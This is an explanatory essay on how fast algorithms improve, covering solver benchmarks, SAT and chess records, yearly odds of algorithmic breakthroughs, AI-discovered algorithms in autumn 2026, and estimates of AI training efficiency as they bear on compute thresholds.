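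Even a 3,300-fold speedup is only about 66% a year, and few people expected it. By the mid-1980s programmers had been improving the simplex method for nearly 40 years, and the general view was that little improvement remained. Then in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that was fast both in theory and in practice. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that no version of the ellipsoid method, by contrast, ever performed satisfactorily in practice. Karmarkar's work led to a new class of solvers and revived interest in simplex, which unexpectedly kept pace with them. Progress nearly stopped after 2004. Bixby found essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between then and 2012, and the 2017 talk repeats this finding. A forecast extrapolated from the recent trend would have been far too low in 1985 and far too high in 2004.

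### A tenfold jump from old ideas

Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses a company opens. A solver typically begins by ignoring that requirement. If the answer is 3.5 warehouses, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most three and another with at least four, and continues splitting until it can prove which whole-number answer is best. The number of cases can grow enormously, so most improvements are ways to avoid examining some of them.

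Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical machines and 1,892 real problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two could solve, and took the geometric mean of the speedups (an average for ratios, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out). Multiplying the eleven results gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold, or about 90% a year.

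Two versions stand out, one from 1994 that was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor and one from 1998 that was more than ten times faster. At the average pace, a tenfold gain would have taken about three and a half years. The 1998 gain came from existing ideas. For some thirty years, researchers had published techniques that commercial solvers hardly used, such as cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. The CPLEX team set out to include as many of these techniques as possible in one version. Although the techniques were public, Bixby believes that leading researchers would have said beforehand that such a speedup was impossible.

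The total of 29,000 needs more caution than the individual jumps. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly, also with a 30,000-second limit, and found an average speedup of only 67.9. The time limit probably explains most of the difference. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems in time, and a direct comparison counts each of the others as 30,000 seconds, even if that version would have needed a century. Comparing neighboring versions reduces this distortion, because both can often finish the same problems. But the set of problems then changes at every step, so the 29,000, which Bixby calls a projection, isn't the average speedup on any fixed set.

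The people who produce these figures often sell the software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed and analyzed the benchmark behind one such record and had an incentive to show large gains. Mittelmann recounts that in 2018 Gurobi advertised its lead over two rivals on 99 selected problems as though they were Mittelmann's whole benchmark. Gurobi apologized, and both rivals asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all the benchmarks.

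### Faster answers and first answers

Koch and colleagues give a more cautious estimate for the two decades after 2000. They ran several solvers from around 2001 and several from 2020 on the same modern computer, then compared the best results from each generation. On the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the newer solvers were about 50 times faster, a gain of 22% a year. On linear programs they were nine times faster, a gain of about 12% a year. Faster hardware multiplied both speedups by another 20.

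These averages omit the largest change. In a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, none of the old solvers could finish 149 within a day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average on these 149, and less than ten minutes on 123 of them. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of about 830, but Koch and colleagues call that figure misleading because the old solvers might have needed another hour or another thousand years.

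They show how much the choice matters by calculating the average speedup on the collection in several ways. Each calculation sets a time limit and counts an unsolved problem as taking that long, ten times as long or a hundred times as long.

| Time limit | Unsolved counts as the limit | Unsolved counts as 10 times the limit | Unsolved counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
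| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The implied rate of progress ranges from about 20% to 57% a year, even though the solvers and the problems are the same throughout. A single yearly figure for software progress therefore depends heavily on how failures are counted.

According to Koch and colleagues, a hard problem usually goes through three stages. A better algorithm makes it solvable for the first time, then better algorithms and hardware both steadily reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, only hardware makes much difference. In 2008, no solver could solve a particular linear program with 29 million variables. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and about a decade after that, newer software on a much larger machine took 16.5 hours, a speedup of about 200 times. No speedup can be calculated for the first solution because there was no earlier solving time to compare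 it with.

Faster machines would not have brought that first step much sooner. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of two let them solve only 14 more problems. A compute-equivalent gain is hard to define in such cases, because no realistic amount of extra computing would let the old method match the new one.

### New solvers on old computers

Fichte and colleagues compared three satisfiability solvers from 1996–2003 with three from 2016–2019. They ran all six on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, giving each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

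| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| Old solvers, at least one of three | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| New solvers, at least one of three | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, compared with 80 for old software on the new computer. Both combinations solved 124 when counting every problem that at least one of the three solvers could handle. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

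The result depends on a single set of problems, which Fichte and colleagues chose partly because it was neither too hard for the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones. Many of the problems came from competitions held between 2009 and 2012, so developers of the newer solvers could have tuned their programs on them. On the other hand, the old computer may have put the new solvers at a disadvantage. The winner of the 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, and Fichte and colleagues suspect its design relied on features of modern hardware.

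The table also shows that software's share of the progress depends on which computer researchers use to compare the solvers. The newer solvers solved 41 more problems than the old ones on the old computer, but 111 more on the new one. The newer computer let the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more, so each kind of progress increased the gain from the other.

Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. Knuth's oldest design tries values for the variables and backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction. On the 2019 computer, it solved four problems, or 45 when a separate program simplified them first. A later design identifies what caused each contradiction and adds a rule to avoid repeating it. It solved 98 problems without the simplifier and 104 with it.

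This technique, called clause learning, spread in the late 1990s and almost immediately made solvers thousands of times faster on some problems. In historical results that Grace reproduces, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds on one problem and a 1996 solver took 0.02 seconds, making it about 15,000 times faster. João Marques-Silva, who compiled the results, had helped to write the 1996 solver. It is also unclear whether all the runs used the same hardware, but computers could not plausibly have improved enough in two years to explain much of the difference. The regular competitions that supply Grace's smoother data began in 2002, after this speedup.

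### What chess adds

Chess seems like a good independent check, since people have rated chess programs for decades. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year. A 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. Hardware seems to account for roughly half of this gain, but the estimates vary widely.

The later data are harder to interpret. In 2008 the Swedish rating list jumped when a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the list moved to faster computers. Two other lists jumped at about the same time without changing hardware, so at least part of the gain probably came from software. But an organizer of one of those two lists thought that changes in the rating method had caused some of its later jumps. Ratings then stayed roughly flat until Grace's data end in 2013, before neural networks became standard in chess programs. The data support a long period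 of steady progress, but they are too messy to show how large the sudden gains were.

### Why the curves look smooth

Average speed can rise steadily even when each problem improves in a single jump. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 problems, each problem becomes 1,000 times faster to solve on one day and otherwise never changes. If those days are spread evenly over ten years, a tenth of the problems jump each year, and the geometric mean of the speeds roughly doubles annually, since 2^10 is about 1,000.

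*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* attributes some of the smoothness of progress in linear programming to the measure's combining many problems of varying difficulty. In Koch and colleagues' data, one problem took the old software 32 hours on an old machine and the new software less than three seconds on a modern one. The old solver examined 28,354 cases, and the new one didn't need to split the problem at all. For another problem, hardware and software together made the solution only 33 times faster.

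Programs also improve through many small additions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes progress in solvers as cumulative, with no single technique responsible for the gains. Simplifying one part of a problem can allow another technique to simplify it further, and when programmers switch off one technique, others often make up for some of the loss. A few ideas, such as clause learning, changed a whole field at once. But most help only with certain problems, and Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems.

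The theoretical record has neither of these smoothing effects, because Sherry and Thompson tracked one growth rate per family and counted only improvements to it. The two records can therefore look quite different even if both describe the same field accurately.

Whether the average or an individual problem matters for a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. General ability across many tasks resembles the benchmark average, so a regulator who tracks it might see a fairly steady trend. A single dangerous ability resembles one problem in the benchmark. It could go from infeasible to needing little compute between two revisions of the law while the average hardly moved. In the imaginary benchmark, a 1,000-fold gain on one problem raises the average by 0.7%.

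## How often does a large, unexpected speedup arrive?

In records that end in 2019, a better algorithm for any one textbook problem arrived about once every few decades, and a much better one less often. That rate may no longer apply. In October and November 2026, AI systems found faster methods for at least six well-known problems, some of which people had tried and failed to speed up for half a century. On inputs of a million items, though, none of the six methods would be even ten times faster than the best earlier one.

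### From a count to a yearly chance

Sherry and Thompson found 276 algorithms in their 113 families, counting only the first in each family and those that later lowered its growth rate. Subtracting the 113 first algorithms leaves 163 improvements, or an average of 1.44 per family.

Dividing 1.44 by the number of years in which an average family could have improved gives a yearly chance. That chance would be about 1.8% if every family had existed from 1940, when the study starts, to 2019. But many families are younger (23 date from the 1970s alone), which raises the rate. An average age of 48 years gives 3% a year, and an average age of 30 gives nearly 5%. The study's figures for single decades suggest the same range. In the 1970s, 34% of the families that already existed improved at least once, or about 4% a year, and the share fell in later decades.

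If p is the chance of an improvement in any one year, then over t years:

chance of at least one improvement = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If a problem has an assumed 3% chance of improving each year, the chance of at least one improvement in five years is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. That chance reaches 50% after about 23 years. Someone who follows ten unrelated problems should see at least one improve in about a quarter of years.

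The formula uses the same rate for every family and every year, but the rate varies across both. About half the families have hardly improved. If the other half accounted for all 163 improvements, their rate would be about 6% a year and the rest would have a rate of zero. For a family picked at random, the five-year chance would then fall only from 14% to 13%, but the 20-year chance would fall from 46% to 36%. Improvements also come in bunches, as they did for the maximum subarray problem.

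### Large steps are rarer

The 3% covers any reduction in growth rate, even one from n^2.9 to n^2.8, which cuts the work only fourfold for a million items and twofold for a thousand.

Sherry and Thompson also calculated how often algorithm families moved between broad classes of growth rate. For each year, they divided the number of families that moved from, say, n³ to n² by the number that could have, including any that had just entered the n³ class. Averaged over all years, the chance of a move was 1.55% a year from n³ to n² and 0.5% a year from n² to n.

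| Type of improvement | Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (assumed rate) | 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| From n³ to n² | 1.55% | 7.5% | 14% | 27% |
| From n² to n | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |

For a million items, a full step from n² to n cuts the work a millionfold. Some recorded moves are much smaller, because the study rounds growth rates up to the next class. An algorithm that takes n^2.1 steps counts as n³, so replacing it with an n² method counts as a move between classes even though the gain is only fourfold. An n² family can also improve to n log n, which is a separate move with its own odds, so the 0.5% underestimates the chance that such a family makes some large gain.

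In programs that people actually run, most improvements are far smaller than tenfold. Of the eleven CPLEX upgrades Bixby tested, only the 1998 one reached tenfold. One such gain in 16 years suggests a rate of about 6% a year, but a single event is consistent with any true rate from about 0.2% to 35%. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a note for the AI evaluation group METR, lists gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from four more recent annual releases of the rival solver Gurobi.

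### Multiplication in 1960, search trees in 1971

People multiplied large numbers in essentially the same way for millennia, and mathematicians believed that no faster way existed. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved them wrong in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. He had just heard Andrey Kolmogorov conjecture at a Moscow seminar that the school method's n² steps were necessary.

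To multiply 47 by 86, the school method uses four products of single digits: 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6. Karatsuba's method uses only three multiplications. It starts with 4 × 8 = 32 and 7 × 6 = 42, then adds the digits of each number and multiplies the sums, 11 × 14 = 154. Subtracting 32 and 42 from 154 leaves 80, the sum of the other two products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 8. The answer is 3,200 + 800 + 42 = 4,042.

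Saving one product in four makes little difference for two-digit numbers, but the same trick works when each "digit" is half of a very long number. It can be applied again to the halves of those halves, so the saving compounds. The growth rate falls from n² to about n^1.585. Ignoring constants, this makes multiplication 18 times faster for numbers with a thousand digits and 300 times faster for numbers with a million. Nothing in the preceding centuries suggested that such a large gain was near.

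Search trees improved soon after computer scientists began studying them. A search tree stores words so that a program can find one through a series of comparisons, going left at each branch if the target word comes earlier in the alphabet and right if it comes later. Common words should be near the top, and the problem is to find the tree that needs the fewest comparisons on average. Twenty words can form about 6.6 billion trees, and each additional word multiplies that number by nearly four.

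According to Sherry and Thompson, two papers from 1971 made it unnecessary to check every possible tree. Donald Knuth's method finds the best tree for each short run of neighboring words and reuses those answers for longer runs, which takes about n³ steps for n words. T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker then reduced the growth rate to n log n. For 20 words, there are 6.6 billion trees to check, but Knuth's method takes about 8,000 steps and Hu and Tucker's takes fewer than 100.

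The real history was less abrupt. Edgar Gilbert and Edward Moore had already published an n³ method for a closely related problem in 1959, and Knuth reduced this to n². Hu and Tucker solved a simpler version in which the words appear only at the ends of branches. What textbooks record as one leap can be several smaller steps, some of them on slightly different problems.

### Why discovery slowed

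Sherry and Thompson offer three possible reasons for the slowdown after the 1970s. Some algorithms had become optimal. Researchers may also have found the easy ideas first, leaving those that are harder to find or bring smaller gains. Or researchers may have turned to approximate methods, though they may have done so because exact methods had stopped improving.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Liu's lower bounds support the first, and Li and colleagues found that work on approximate methods has kept growing, which fits the third. But approximate methods have also had diminishing returns. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an extreme example from the traveling salesman problem. The guarantee of a route at most 1.5 times the shortest dates from 1976. Nobody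 improved it until 2020, when the figure fell to 1.5 − 10^−36.

The explanations lead to different forecasts because a proven lower bound is permanent, while a shortage of ideas or attention can end. Before 2026 it was hard to tell the two explanations apart, because computer scientists often treated a problem as finished when nobody had beaten the best algorithm for decades, even without a proof that it was optimal.

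### What AI systems found in the autumn of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several of them. Few of the results concern the kind of progress that Sherry and Thompson measured. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) sorts the computer science papers into 40 topics, and only about eight of these are faster exact algorithms. Most of the others are approximate methods or proofs that something is hard to compute. One of the eight is an algorithm that takes 2^(0.49n) steps to find which of n numbers add up to a given target. The classic method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, so for 100 numbers the new algorithm needs about half as many.

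#### Fourier transforms

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n operations for n samples. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October result reduced this to n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is 10^−13. For a million samples, the standard method takes roughly 20 million operations, and the new formula would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation. Cook called the result amazing but of no practical value for now, and added that larger improvements might follow.

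It grew within seven weeks. On November 24 OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that, apart from constant factors, no method of the same kind can use fewer. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this could reduce the operations needed for a million samples by at most a factor of four to five, ignoring constant factors. Real programs will probably gain much less, because the proof counts only arithmetic steps and actual transforms spend most of their time moving data to and from memory. The proof also allows enormous or numerically delicate constants, which a real computer would struggle to handle.

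#### Integer multiplication

The fastest ways to multiply very long numbers use Fourier transforms. In 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that takes on the order of n log n steps for n-bit numbers, which most experts thought was optimal. OpenAI's October release included a faster method. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) gives the reduction in the exponent of log n as 2^−182, which saves about five parts in 10^55 for numbers with a million bits.

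Harvey nevertheless considers it an enormous improvement. All the progress since 1971 had come from removing factors that grow even more slowly than a small power of log n. The new saving therefore exceeds all of them for large enough inputs, but those inputs are numbers too large for any computer ever to store.

Vitalik Buterin's vitalik.eth post *What AI math is like* (2026) explains that the method is faster because it arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions and performs the transforms along all of them at once, instead of one after another. This groups many small steps into batches, and a new trick computes each batch slightly faster. The trick saves time only when there are many dimensions and a huge number of batches, which helps explain why the method is useless at ordinary sizes. Buterin finds that most, but not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are "galactic"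 in this sense.

An online project has been increasing the saving in small steps. One entry, *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)* by 1337isnot1337, raises the reduction in the exponent to 0.003, about 0.00004 more than the entry before it. A reduction of 0.003 is vastly larger than the earlier 2^−182, but it still saves less than 1% for a million bits.

#### Minimum spanning trees

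Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the cost of each possible link. Choosing which links to build is called the minimum spanning tree problem. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), published on November 23, presents a method whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three computer scientists credit an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with all the main ideas.

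The problem had been open for decades, but there was almost nothing left to gain in practice. A method that makes random choices already achieved linear time. The best method without randomness took n steps times a factor that grows so slowly it never exceeds 4 for any input a computer could hold.

The first version of the new method was far worse than existing ones because of its large constant factors. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) cites an early analysis that put it at up to 944 comparisons per link. A company with a million links could instead sort them by cost, using about 19 comparisons per link, and then pick the cheapest useful ones in order. Before the end of November, Bosagh Zadeh had reduced the 944 to 5.824. The same paper proves that some networks require at least 1.641 comparisons per link, so the bound can fall by at most another factor of about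 3.5.

This 160-fold reduction took days and matters more for forecasting than the small size of the original gain. A breakthrough's initial size can be a poor guide to its size a month later, especially when AI systems can work on improving it.

#### Problems that researchers had assumed were hard

The autumn's discoveries also undermined some of the evidence that old algorithms were optimal. Anthropic's models found a faster method for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and another for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Computer scientists had widely assumed that these problems required essentially n² and n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports new running times of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. For a million items, that means about 1.1% and 0.7% fewer steps, ignoring constant factors.

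Each of these discoveries also speeds up other problems. The post estimates that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to the shortest-path problem, so a faster method for one problem gives a faster method for the rest of its group. The yearly odds above treat families as independent, but one idea can speed up dozens of them at once. Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different method for 3SUM and extended it to sums of any fixed odd number of terms.

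OpenAI also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a basic form of satisfiability, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new method takes roughly 2^(n log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps. If the hidden constant were 1, the method would be faster than trying every setting of the variables only for formulas with more than 65,536 variables, and at that size either approach would need more than 10^19,000 steps. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer work. Faster algorithms may therefore exist for some of the families that Liu classified as optimal.

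| Problem | Best earlier growth rate | New growth rate | Gain for a million items, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform, October | n log n | n(log n)^(1−10^−13) | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| Fourier transform, November | n log n | about n√(log n) | At most 4 to 5 times |
| Integer multiplication, October | n log n | n(log n)^(1−2^−182) | 5 parts in 10^55 |
| Integer multiplication, online project | n log n | n(log n)^0.997 | 0.9% |
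| Minimum spanning tree | n times a factor of at most 4 | n | At most 4 times |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% |

### Has AI changed the rate?

In August 2026, before any of these results, Cunningham and Rush checked public records from several fields for faster progress since about January 2026, as a sign that AI had sped up discovery. The clearest change was in computer security. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, although Cunningham and Rush found it hard to measure.

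Researchers who examined seven records of algorithmic efficiency saw no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 when tested on a single machine, and 2026 didn't stand out. In a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, an ordinary improvement for that contest. The researchers found the lack of acceleration puzzling, given how many AI-assisted optimizations companies had announced.

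The exponent for matrix multiplication, one of the seven records, had fallen by just 0.0024 in six steps after 2010, and then in October OpenAI lowered it by 0.12. A record can therefore show no acceleration one month and a historically large improvement two months later, with no sign of it in the earlier data.

In October and November, AI systems improved algorithms for at least six problems of the kind that textbooks cover: Fourier transforms, integer multiplication, matrix multiplication, spanning trees, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. At the old rate of 3% a year per family, 113 families would produce about 0.6 improvements in two months. If improvements arrived independently at that rate, the probability of six or more in that time would be roughly 1 in 36,000.

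But these six were not independent. OpenAI released three of them on the same day, and the methods for 3SUM and shortest paths share a key component. Counting each of those groups as one event leaves three, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Even that figure is too low, because the two months were chosen after seeing the results. The case for a real change is still strong, because AI produced the main ideas in all six and experts had been stuck on some of the problems for decades.

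Two months of data can't show whether the higher rate will last. When a powerful new method becomes available, researchers can apply it to every old problem at once, and the rate falls after they have solved those within its reach. A permanently faster rate would begin with the same burst. The number of improvements in 2027 will be better evidence of which is happening. In some families, such as the Fourier transform, AI systems have already ruled out further asymptotic improvement by proving matching lower bounds.

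The successes also don't show how often AI fails. In July OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 100 problems in total, each solution cost up to $20,000 with the failures included, and if it tried 10,000, up to $2 million. The higher that cost, the less the announcement implies about how soon an AI system could improve a particular algorithm that someone needs.

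There is even less evidence on large practical gains. None of the six improvements gives a tenfold speedup for a million items, but six is a small sample. If 39% of AI-discovered improvements were at least tenfold, six chosen at random would still include none about 5% of the time. The six also come from a field where the best algorithms were already close to optimal at realistic input sizes, so there was little to gain.

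Public records may also miss the most valuable discoveries. Cunningham and Rush think it is quite plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient training methods at an increasing rate without disclosing them. A company has to publish a proof to gain prestige from it, but a cheaper way to train models is worth most while competitors don't have it.

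## How fast has AI training become more efficient?

Leading AI companies rarely publish their best training methods, so most estimates of training efficiency come from outsiders who analyze published models or train small ones themselves. Most of these estimates imply that the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year. The factor depends on the size of the training run, and the most detailed experiments used at most a millionth of the lowest compute threshold in any enacted law. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released data on their own models. Progress seems to have sped up, but it is unclear how much of the change came from better methods.

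### What a compute-equivalent gain measures

A compute-equivalent gain compares an older training method, A, with a newer one, B, at the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function of C, the compute that A uses, and not as a single number:

training with B on C ÷ f(C) FLOP matches training with A on C FLOP

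A "method" here includes the model's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and how the developer divides compute between using a larger model and training on more text.

Scaling laws show when f(C) is the same for every C. In a simple scaling law,

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The values of a and α depend on the method. If A has the exponent α, B has the exponent β and both have the same floor, setting the two losses equal gives

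f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for small and large runs. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With made-up values of α = 0.07 and β = 0.10, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so a fivefold gain at 10^16 FLOP becomes a 5,000-fold gain at 10^26.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that a scale-dependent method can even make small runs worse. A researcher who tests such a method only on small models would reject it.

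### Two early estimates

Hernandez and Brown published the first widely cited estimate in 2020, for image recognition. They found that by 2019, researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less training compute, an average gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The comparison is unusually clean because the target accuracy stayed the same, but it covers only one level of performance, which the best classifiers had long since passed.

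The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 test results on two standard collections of text, from models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted scaling laws with extra terms for progress over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, and that the total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold.

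The estimate is very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, or a yearly gain of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold. The two headline figures also imply slightly different yearly gains, 2.8-fold for halving every eight months and about 2.5-fold for a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years.

Whitfill argued in 2025 that the method overstates progress. Ho and colleagues compared models trained by different teams, and in such data the models with more compute also tend to be more efficient, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency. According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this might reduce the total about tenfold. That would leave a 2,200-fold gain over eleven years, which is still a doubling every year.

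### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested five kinds of component:

- activation functions, the simple formulas that each artificial neuron applies to its input
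- positional encodings, which mark the order of the tokens
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- learning-rate schedules, which set how much the parameters change at each stage of training
- optimizers, the procedures that calculate those changes

Common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Better activation functions and positional encodings each saved a little compute. Normalization and the choice of optimizer mattered more, but neither brought a twofold gain.

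The researchers also combined the improvements in one model and compared it with an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017. If the individual gains had multiplied, the modern model would have needed 21.7 times less compute. It needed 7.9 times less, so the improvements partly overlapped. Multiplying gains from separate papers can therefore produce an estimate that is far too high.

Three other kinds of improvement were hard to test in this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token, added a factor of about 2. Better data added a factor of at most 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens added about 1.6. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of 76, about 1/290 of 22,000.

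### Gains that appear only in large runs

Improvements that help more in larger training runs could explain much of the difference. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and fitted a scaling law to each type. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back directly at every earlier token.

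The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold, in line with earlier estimates of the same change, including 60-fold by Ho and colleagues and 20- to 50-fold in another study.

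Most later improvements didn't behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer with older ones, and the loss of this "retro" model fell with compute at almost the same rate as the modern version's. The newer components therefore seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

They calculated that the gain from another change, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, also depends on scale. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla, after one of its models, found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar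 results in small training runs but increasingly different results in larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the 2023 compute level in their trend for notable models.

| Change | Extrapolated gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
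| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and one of them was a single new design. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times even the extrapolated total. Better data or many small, untested improvements might explain the gap.

#### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. If it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio since Chinchilla, its training took about 10^17 FLOP. The figures for 2023 therefore extrapolate the curves to about 130,000 times that compute, and 10^26 FLOP is nearly 8,000 times higher than that.

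A small error in an exponent becomes a large error when extrapolated that far. Kaplan's recipe was wrong partly because it used exponents estimated from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues checked what would happen if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller. The exact gains differed, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total.

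The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments provide weaker support for the figure of 352 than for the conclusion that a few changes matter much more at scale.

### Measured progress without new ideas

When gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can grow without any new discovery, and how fast it grows depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the historical trend for notable models. The models' compute-equivalent gain would grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at 2 compared with an ordinary Transformer.

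The 63% comes entirely from spending more on compute. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain over an LSTM about 2.2 times larger. If the largest training runs stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the efficiency gains measured in earlier studies.

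Developers with small compute budgets have benefited much less. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

The choice of baseline matters less for companies' internal figures. Davidson thinks AI companies probably test new methods every few months against ones they used recently. Scale can't change much in that time, so it has little effect on these comparisons. Companies haven't published the data that would confirm this.

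### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't easily measure the effect of better training text, because a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

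The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The oldest text collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections start from scrapes of the whole web and filter them, in some cases with a classifier trained to recognize text that improves a model.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer text collection helped old models about as much as new ones. Together they imply a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

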